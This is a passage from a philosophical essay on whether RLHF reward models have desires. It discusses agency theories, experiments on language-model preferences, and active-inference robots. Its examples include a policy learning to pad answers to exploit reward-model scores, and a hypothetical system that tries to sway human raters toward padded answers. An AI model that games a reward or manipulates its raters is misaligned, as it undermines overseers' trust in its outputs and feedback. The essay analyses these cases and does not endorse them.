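Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learned to output "panda" when that pattern occurs, partly because of this correlation. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. A reward model meets them in the same way. Some internal pattern correlates with padded answers, and the network learned to give high scores when that pattern occurs.

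Butlin's remedy is to require learning to be sensitive to the consequences of outputs. He contrasts AlexNet with a system that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. In a game, opening a door may earn no points but lead to a room full of treasure. When the system reaches the treasure, it raises its estimate of the value of the move it just made. On later attempts, that higher estimate raises the estimates for earlier moves, until the estimate for opening the door is high too. The system comes to open the door because of what follows, and Butlin thinks this makes it an agent with a goal.

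AlexNet couldn't learn anything like this, because its training program supplied the right label after each picture and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. The same is true of a standard reward model, which learns from a rater's choice between two outputs. Developers often collect new comparisons after using the reward model to train a policy, so its scores can affect the data they later use to retrain it. But the loss for each pair measures only how well the scores predict the rater's choice. As Butlin says of AlexNet, a learning method that ignores such effects can't teach a system to exploit them.

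On this view, a reward model isn't an agent, but not because developers have frozen it. Butlin thinks a frozen Atari player is still an agent because its past learning explains its moves. He denies that a network trained by supervised learning to copy the player's every move would be an agent. Many people will find this hard to accept, since the copy would play just as well. But rejecting this part of the view would do little to support the claim that reward models are agents, because they don't behave like the Atari player.

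The policy may be a better candidate than the reward model. Butlin argues that language models trained only to predict the next word aren't agents. To choose words for the sake of later ones, a model would need training in which its outputs became its inputs, and some way to evaluate whole sequences. Policy training can supply both, since each word becomes part of the input for the next and the reward model scores the finished answer. So training against a reward model might turn a policy into an agent, even though the reward model isn't one.

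Much of this does not apply to generative reward models, which write out their verdicts. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning to match raters' choices, so they might count as agents on Butlin's view. But such training would most naturally give them the goal of matching the raters. A quiz show contestant who has to guess the public's favorite pizza topping wants to guess correctly and doesn't care which topping it is. Similarly, a reward model with this kind of goal would want its verdicts to be accurate, which is different from wanting policies to write padded answers.

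On action-based theories, desire depends on what a system would do, so it matters directly whether a reward model is an agent. Supporters of the reward-based theory can reply that desire doesn't require agency, but they still face the difficulty that the reward model's scores drive learning in a different network.

### What happens to an evaluation next

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, searches ahead in roughly this way. Its value network evaluates positions that might arise later in the game, and the program becomes more likely to choose moves predicted to lead to good positions.

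The value network is a useful comparison because, like a reward model, it takes an input and returns an evaluation. Butlin discusses it in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* while asking what an AI system would need to have experiences that feel good or bad. Setting consciousness aside, he suggests that such an experience evaluates something present or imagined and motivates a fitting response, perhaps by causing learning. He tentatively adds that it must feed into further thinking rather than cause action directly. These are conditions for feelings, and a desire needn't be a feeling, but the last condition also helps to distinguish an evaluation that a system uses from a number that it merely produces.

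AlphaGo's evaluations meet this condition because the program uses them to decide what to do. The Atari player's final estimates don't seem to, because they are the last step in its evaluation of each move. Butlin compares these estimates to feelings of motivation. During policy training, a reward model's score is also the last step in its processing. The training algorithm then uses the score to calculate changes to the policy, but it would be a stretch to call that calculation further thinking.

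The reward model's score plays a role a little closer to that of AlphaGo's evaluations when a program uses it to choose the best of several drafts. The role would be closer still if a chatbot planned an answer by generating several possible continuations, scoring each, and revising its plan based on the scores. The reward model could be the same network in all these cases, so Butlin's condition gives a reason to look at the system that uses the evaluations. AlphaGo's value network likewise wouldn't choose moves if someone ran it by itself.

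### Preferences that make no difference to effort

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a coherent ranking of outcomes is strong evidence of desire. They repeatedly asked seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, to choose between two outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving a number of people from a certain country, and worked out a ranking from each model's choices. The rankings were highly consistent, and on average they correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that hadn't been used to produce them.

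The models then entered imaginary competitions to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. In each prompt, the researchers told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each task, they compared an entry written for an outcome in the top third of the model's ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without knowing what was at stake.

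If the rankings expressed desires, the models might be expected to work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. They didn't, although other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the entry written with the change |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Added plea to make a great effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
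| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The plea for effort had a reliable effect in 25 of them, so the judges could detect better work when the models produced it. The plea also improved on the models' ordinary entries, so the models were not already doing their best, but entries written for high-ranked outcomes were no better than the ordinary ones. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

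Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor. The same framing did change the quality of their work when the prize was something harmful, which is some evidence against this. But safety training could make a model respond badly to a harmful request whether or not it believed the story, so disbelief remains possible. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models, and their data don't rule out an effect of two or three percentage points.

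*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers asked five older models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated more highly and did better work on them, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.41. Telling a model that its effort would be pointless made its work worse. Promising a model $1,000 raised its reported motivation and made it more likely to choose a task, but prompts meant to motivate the models had mixed effects on the quality of their work.

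The correlation with quality can be explained without desire. Models gave low ratings to repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, which they would probably do badly however motivated they were. A "motivation" rating may therefore be partly a forecast of performance. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what the model would achieve by doing it well. Their experiment is therefore a better test of whether a preference motivates anything, though Nahum and colleagues' results on choice are still evidence that the ratings are connected with behavior.

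A reward model's ranking is weaker evidence of desire than the rankings in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. Their models could have chosen pandas over elephants, elephants over tigers and tigers over pandas, so the consistency of their choices was an empirical finding. A reward model that gives each output a single number can't rank outputs in a circle, so its design guarantees a consistent ranking.

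Researchers could adapt the experiment for a generative reward model, which can check facts more or less carefully before giving a verdict. They would ask it to judge the same pair of answers several times, changing only what would happen if its verdict was accurate. In one version, developers would train a chatbot to write more of the padded answers that the model usually favors, and in another, fewer. If the model's critiques were reliably more careful when accuracy would lead to more padding, and asking for more effort showed that the critiques could improve, its preference would be functioning partly as a desire. A standard reward model couldn't vary its effort in this way, because it performs the same amount of computation on a text whatever the consequences.

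## Whether being optimized against can turn a predictor into a desirer

A standard reward model doesn't act, feel pleasure or try harder for one outcome than for another. It might still get a desire from the job developers give it when they train a policy on its scores. In the same way, a stone becomes a paperweight when someone puts it on a stack of papers, although nothing inside the stone changes.

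### The argument from role

The case for this has four steps:

1. A state is a desire if it plays the role of a desire, whatever its material.
2. The role of a desire is to stay fixed while something else changes to satisfy it.
3. During policy training, a reward model's scores stay fixed while the optimizer changes the policy until its outputs score highly.
4. So during policy training the scores are desires, and the reward model wants the policy to write high-scoring outputs.

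Many philosophers accept the first step. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) relies on it to argue that some AI systems already have desires. Stalnaker's definition of desire doesn't mention brains, so the paper applies it to language agents, programs that combine a language model with files of memories, goals and plans. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan.

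The second step leaves out much of what makes this example convincing. In Smallville, the agent that had the goal also did the inviting, using what it had learned about its neighbors. In policy training, one network supplies the scores and a separate program changes another network. The argument works only if a desire's role is so simple that it doesn't matter who makes the change or what they know, but then many other things play that role too.

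### Three copies and an exam key

In a hypothetical case, three frozen copies of one reward model each score the padded answer about descaling a kettle 3.0 and the concise answer 1.0.

- A company trains a policy on the first copy's scores, and the policy learns to pad.
- Another company uses the second copy only to measure finished models, which nobody changes in response.
- An internet forum uses the third copy as a filter and blocks any post that scores below 2.0, because readers would probably dislike it. Spammers discover that long posts with numbered steps get through, so they pad their advertisements until the filter accepts them.

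If the argument from role is right, the first copy wants padding and the second doesn't. Someone who likes the comparison with the paperweight could accept that, but what the argument implies about the filter is harder to accept. The filter's scores also stay fixed while spammers change their posts to satisfy them, so it would want spammers to send padded advertisements. It would have acquired this desire when the spammers began experimenting and would lose it if they gave up, although neither event would change anything inside the filter.

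The same thing happens to animals that certainly have desires. Stick insects look like twigs because birds ate their more conspicuous ancestors. Natural selection optimized the insects against birds' ability to recognize food, but a hungry bird doesn't want insects to look like twigs, because it would eat better if they didn't.

An exam key is a simpler case. Students who get hold of a teacher's key may cram until their answers match it, while the key stays the same. If it wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, they will learn to write "Sydney", much as the policy learns to pad, but nobody thinks the key wants them to write it.

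Unlike a sheet of paper, a reward model has inner workings that carry a great deal of information about language and people. But this difference doesn't help to explain why the first copy would have a desire and the second would not, since both carry the same information. If a desire requires both rich information and the right role, the spammers' filter still meets both conditions.

A supporter of the argument could accept that the filter wants padded advertisements. This is consistent, but it gives us no reason to believe the filter has that desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that philosophers such as Daniel Dennett avoid attributing beliefs and desires to thermometers by requiring the attribution to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. The filter gives high scores to text it predicts people will like, and the spammers want to reach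 readers. Those two facts explain why the advertisements got longer, and a desire in the filter would add nothing to the explanation.

### Surroundings and purposes

Another defense is that a mind's states can depend on its surroundings. In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps isn't H₂O. A woman on Earth and her double there could be alike inside, apart from the water in their bodies. Yet when each thinks "I'd like some water", they are thinking about different liquids. Externalist philosophers conclude that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Identical networks in different surroundings might therefore be in different states.

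But in Putnam's example the surroundings affect only *what* each woman wants, since both want a drink. The three copies would have to differ in *whether* they want anything. Some mental states depend on surroundings in this stronger way. A man who knows his car is outside stops knowing it if a thief drives the car away, even if he hears nothing. He still believes the car is there, though, and still wants to drive it to work. Desire seems to resemble belief in this respect, since an event that has no effect on him can't stop him wanting something.

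Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum seem to offer better support in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. They discuss theories on which the brain works by making predictions, and say that a prediction's direction of fit depends on the decision-making system around it. The same set of probabilities could work as a belief in one system and a desire in another. But the surrounding system they have in mind is the rest of the agent. Their claim would therefore help to show that a state inside a network could be a desire because of how other parts of that network use it, but not that a whole network could get a desire from what spammers do with its output.

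Designers' purposes seem to separate the first copy from the third. Engineers connected the first copy to an optimizer to change the policy, whereas the forum would prefer that spammers never learn to satisfy its filter. A criterion based on purpose therefore excludes the filter, but it would wrongly count some exam keys as desirers. A teacher may hand out the key to a practice exam so that students will correct their answers to match it. The key doesn't want anything, even though its purpose is to change what students write.

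A reward model's purpose can also change while the network stays the same. Managers at the company that uses the second copy might decide to encourage developers to adjust their models to the copy's scores, but it is hard to believe that this decision would give the reward model a new desire.

### Looking inside the network

Examining a reward model's internal workings might not settle the matter. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that this would be enough for large language models. In a common method they describe, researchers list the features that a belief or desire should have, then look for an internal state with those features. For beliefs, researchers often train a small network, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence the model is processing is true.

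Friedman and Duede mainly worry that such methods can't rule out rival explanations. For example, a lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, without believing it, and plan and argue much as a believer would. A probe that detects when a model treats a claim as true could give the same reading for belief and for acceptance. In people, we distinguish the two by checking whether someone still relies on the claim when the context and the practical stakes change. Friedman and Duede suspect that desire is similar, and that even perfect access to a model's internals might be neither necessary nor sufficient to detect it. Researchers would need to see how the model behaves in many environments.

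The three copies support half of this conclusion. Because their weights are identical, examining the weights could not reveal a desire that only the first copy has. But the copies also behave identically, since each returns 3.0 for the padded answer. Only the engineers, the spammers and the optimizer behave differently, and observing them would tell us how people use the scores, which we already know.

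Friedman and Duede are mainly concerned with evidence. They repeat a remark by neuroscientists that someone who studied an ostrich feather on its own would be unlikely to discover flight. A biologist may need to watch birds to understand what feathers do, but it doesn't follow that moving a feather to a different bird would change the feather itself. Their argument therefore supports testing systems in varied conditions more than it supports the idea that surroundings create desires.

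Internal evidence could still give engineers a good reason to begin behavioral tests, for example if they found a part of a reward model that tracked whether training favors high or low scores and altered the scores accordingly.

### Whose desire would it be?

The desire might instead belong to a larger system that includes the reward model. In the simulated town of Smallville, for example, all the residents used the same language model, GPT-3.5, but each had a separate record of goals and memories. The goal of holding a party belonged to one resident rather than to the language model, which also generated the neighbors' behavior.

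In policy training there are at least three candidates for the bearer of the desire, and they differ in what they can do about a padded answer:

| Candidate | What it can notice | What it can do | What it can revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model | Features of the prompt and the answer | Return a score | Nothing while its weights are frozen |
| The reward model with its optimizer | Scores, the typical score, and drift from the starting policy | Make answers more or less common | The policy, but not the scores |
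| The developers | Complaints, test results and costs | Stop training, hire raters or change the program | The policy, the reward model and their own plans |

The reward model alone can't detect whether the policy has started padding its answers, so it couldn't detect whether a desire for padding had been satisfied. But if developers penalize length, the reward model and optimizer together can shift the policy towards something else that scores well. The combined system therefore has something like the goal of making the policy's outputs score highly. This isn't a desire to please raters, because the system continues in the same way when they dislike the results. It also isn't a desire for padding, because the system would drop padding if another style scored better.

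Within that system, the reward model determines what counts as success. A desire does roughly the same for a person, so if the combined system wants anything, the reward model may be the part that functions as its desire. But the system probably doesn't want anything. The optimizer doesn't choose its updates based on beliefs about what will raise scores, and it wouldn't look for another way to succeed if engineers froze the policy's weights. The Smallville agent could at least revise its plans in response to events.

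*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* divides a learning system differently, into an agent that acts on its desires and "a little demon" that edits those desires to match a reward signal. The demon follows simple rules and understands nothing about the world. The whole system maximizes reward, but the desires belong to the agent inside it. In policy training, the optimizer resembles the demon and the policy resembles the agent. A reward model trained on human feedback supplies the signal, so it isn't the part with desires.

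The essay is about systems that predict the consequences of their actions and plan ahead, which the basic training step doesn't require. In such a system, an internal prediction of reward can be part of the agent's desires because the agent uses it to choose between plans. The case that a reward model carries a desire would be stronger if a planning agent used the model in this way. That case would depend on the agent's planning, not on whether anyone had trained another network on the model's scores.

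The developers have by far the clearest desire. They want a policy that people like, and when users complain about six paragraphs on kettles, they can retrain the reward model, strengthen the penalty for drift or abandon the project. Desires also explain why the spammers change their posts and the students change their answers. In each case, what someone optimizes against is a means to something they want.

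Something that only judges may still have desires. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, mentions a fussy toddler who rejects kiwi, a toastie and Vegemite in turn. He uses the example to show how slowly yes-or-no answers can lead to a solution, but the scene also resembles policy training, because the toddler judges each offer and the parent does all the searching. Yet the toddler wants something. She might also point at the cupboard, try to open it herself, or cry if her parent gave up. A toddler who only gave verdicts, and gave the same ones whether or not food was on its way, would be more like a reward model, and it would be much less clear that she wanted a snack.

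### The handshake robot

A predictor that acts to make its own predictions true would have a better claim to desires. Imagine a robot that shakes hands. It predicts where its hand will be, and its motors push the hand towards the predicted position. If the other person holds the hand 10 cm lower than the robot predicted, the robot can change the prediction, push upwards, or do some of each. One adjustable parameter, w, determines the mixture. In a simplified version, the robot chooses the new prediction z that makes this quantity as small as possible:

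(x − z)² + w × (z − m)²

Here x is the hand's actual position and m is the position the robot originally expected. The first term is the cost of a prediction that doesn't match the hand, and the second is the cost of departing from the original expectation. The best choice is

z = (x + w × m) / (1 + w)

so the prediction moves by 10 / (1 + w) centimeters, and the motors push to close the rest of the gap:

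| w | Change in the prediction | Gap left for the arm to close |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 cm | 0.9 cm |
| 1 | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| 9 | 1 cm | 9 cm |

At the lowest setting the handshake is limp, because the robot changes its prediction almost completely. At the highest it is forceful, because the robot keeps most of its prediction and uses force to move the other person's hand. Only one number in the program differs between the two settings, but the prediction works mostly like a belief at the lowest and more like a desire at the highest.

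In *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle*, Sawada, Ohata and Tani (2023) tested a more sophisticated version on Torobo, a humanoid robot. They trained a network to move its arms in four repeating patterns. An experimenter then held both arms and tried to guide the robot from one pattern into another. The network's weights stayed fixed, but it kept revising its estimate of what was happening, with a penalty for revisions that depended on w.

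The experimenter needed more force when w was higher. (The values of w here aren't comparable with those in the simplified version.) With w above 0.1, he could hardly start a change of pattern and ended up following the robot. Below 0.01, the robot's movements became noisy. The robot also resisted unfamiliar changes of pattern more than familiar ones. Even with w at 0.01, the experimenter managed only 24 of 30 changes that hadn't occurred in training.

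In that experiment, people set the parameter. In *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing*, Oyama, Sawada and Tani (2026) let the robot itself switch between a high and a low setting. It became likely to switch to the low setting when its estimates had matched the last 100 time steps poorly, and to switch back when they had matched well. In one task, a person kept guiding the arms through a single familiar pattern for 200 steps at a time. The torque used to measure conflict between robot and person averaged 6.86 newton-meters at the high setting and 3.57 at the low one. The robot also predicted the next movement better at the low setting, with an average error of 0.12 instead of 0.33.

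The researchers chose the switching rule and its thresholds in advance, so the robot decided only when to switch. It tends to keep to its own movement until the mismatch has lasted a while, and then it gives way. That would be a rather weak desire, since people often go on wanting things they persistently fail to get.

It isn't clear that Torobo wants anything even at the high setting, since a stiff spring also pushes back harder than a slack one. But the important difference from reward models is that when the robot's arm isn't where it predicted, the mismatch drives the motors, which can make the prediction true.

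Nothing like this happens when developers train a policy. Freezing a reward model is like turning the robot's parameter all the way up after removing its arms. In the kettle case, the reward model greatly overestimates how many raters will choose the padded answer. The optimizer doesn't respond to this mismatch, and making padded answers more common doesn't reduce it. For the prediction to become true, raters' preferences would have to change, and a policy's outputs could conceivably change them.

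### Goals as predictions

Some scientists and philosophers think that animals work rather like the handshake robot. According to the theory of active inference, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either revise it or move the body to make the prediction come true. On this theory, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects this because it expects not to be hungry in the future (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020, *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*).

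If this theory is right, a predictor might become a desirer without any new kind of state, just by holding some predictions fixed and acting on them. But critics ask why an animal that only minimizes errors wouldn't find a dark room, predict darkness, and stay there. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, considers this problem serious and argues that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or would require an impossible amount of computation. He also passes on the worry that if people perceive whatever their brains predict, and goals are predictions too, a person would have to hallucinate having reached a goal in order to move towards it.

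The philosopher Andy Clark replies in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that desires are webs of prior "beliefs", some of which can cause action, so one construct serves as both belief and desire. Junker and colleagues explain that the relevant predictions are about what people would observe if they acted in a certain way. Someone predicts the result of an action, notices that it hasn't happened yet, and reduces the prediction error by acting. The weight the brain gives a prediction determines how strongly it motivates the person.

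In *Perception versus action*, Shea (2013) granted that perception and action might use the same computation, but argued that the states involved have different directions of fit. In perception, the brain adjusts its expectations to match what the senses report. In action, it holds a goal fixed, and the error remains until the animal moves. For example, an animal with a fixed target for blood sugar can't remove the error by sitting in a dark room, so it has to go out and eat. On this account, predictive processing still includes goals but describes them as predictions, and it leaves unexplained why the brain treats some of them as fixed.

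For a reward model, the answer to that question is simply that developers chose to freeze the weights. But unlike a frozen reward model, the animal in Shea's example also acts to reach its fixed target.

Yon and colleagues doubt that one prediction can be a belief and a desire at the same time. If my hand is by my side and I want it to be holding a mug, a single state can't represent both where my hand is and where I want it to be. Giving more weight to the prediction that the hand is holding the mug means giving less weight to evidence that it isn't. Yet people watch their hands as they reach and correct the movement if something disturbs it, so they evidently keep track of the hand's actual position while aiming for the one they want. *Active inference and speech motor control* takes up the same objection, noting that it seems possible to believe that one outcome is most likely while wanting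 another.

In a later paper that Junker and colleagues discuss, Klein raised a further difficulty about learning that something is no longer worth having. The prediction "when I'm thirsty, I drink water" can make someone drink only if it survives long periods of thirst without water. But it should change at once if the person learns that the water is contaminated. A rule for when to revise the prediction would need an enormous list of exceptions. Someone with separate beliefs and desires can keep the same beliefs about where water is and stop wanting to drink it.

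Junker and colleagues argue that newer versions of active inference have implicitly brought desires back. In these versions, an agent represents its expectations about the environment separately from its preferred outcomes. It rates each plan by how much the plan would reduce uncertainty and how close it would come to those outcomes. In their example, an agent prefers seeing red but finds blue wherever it goes. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. Because the agent updates its expectations and preferences separately, they say, it has both beliefs and desires, even though the mathematics describes both as probabilities.

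Others disagree about how much of the ordinary distinction between belief and desire survives. *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) rejects the worry that active inference conflicts with everyday talk of desires because its equations have no term for them. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) explains motivation through "first priors", which are predictions that take priority over others. *Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) calls the division between belief and desire unnecessary and defines desire as a kind of inference that begins with the agent's own emotional state. These proposals all concern agents that act, so none implies that a standard reward model has desires.

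### What a reward model would need

The blue and red example suggests that developers could add a separate record of which answers the model would prefer raters to choose. A standard reward model only predicts which answers raters will choose. If raters turn out to dislike padding, retraining changes the model's only ranking of the answers, leaving no preference for padding to conflict with the new prediction.

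Suppose developers built a system that predicted raters' choices, saw the results, and could attach a short note to each pair of answers. It might learn that only 20% of raters choose the padded answer, predict this correctly from then on, and still attach notes praising thoroughness. If the notes had no effect, it might try showing the padded answer first. If most raters came to choose the padded answer, it might stop. On an action-based theory, this would be good evidence that the system wanted raters to prefer padding, because it would correctly predict that most would reject the padded answer and would try different ways to change that.

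Researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that a system rewarded for accurate predictions was influencing raters only to make them easier to predict. Such a system would want accuracy, if it wanted anything, and would push raters towards concise answers just as readily. Researchers could test this by making concise answers easier to promote than padded ones. A system that wanted accuracy would switch to promoting concise answers, while one that wanted padding would keep promoting padded answers even if its predictions became less accurate. It could do so even if nobody had ever trained a policy on its scores.
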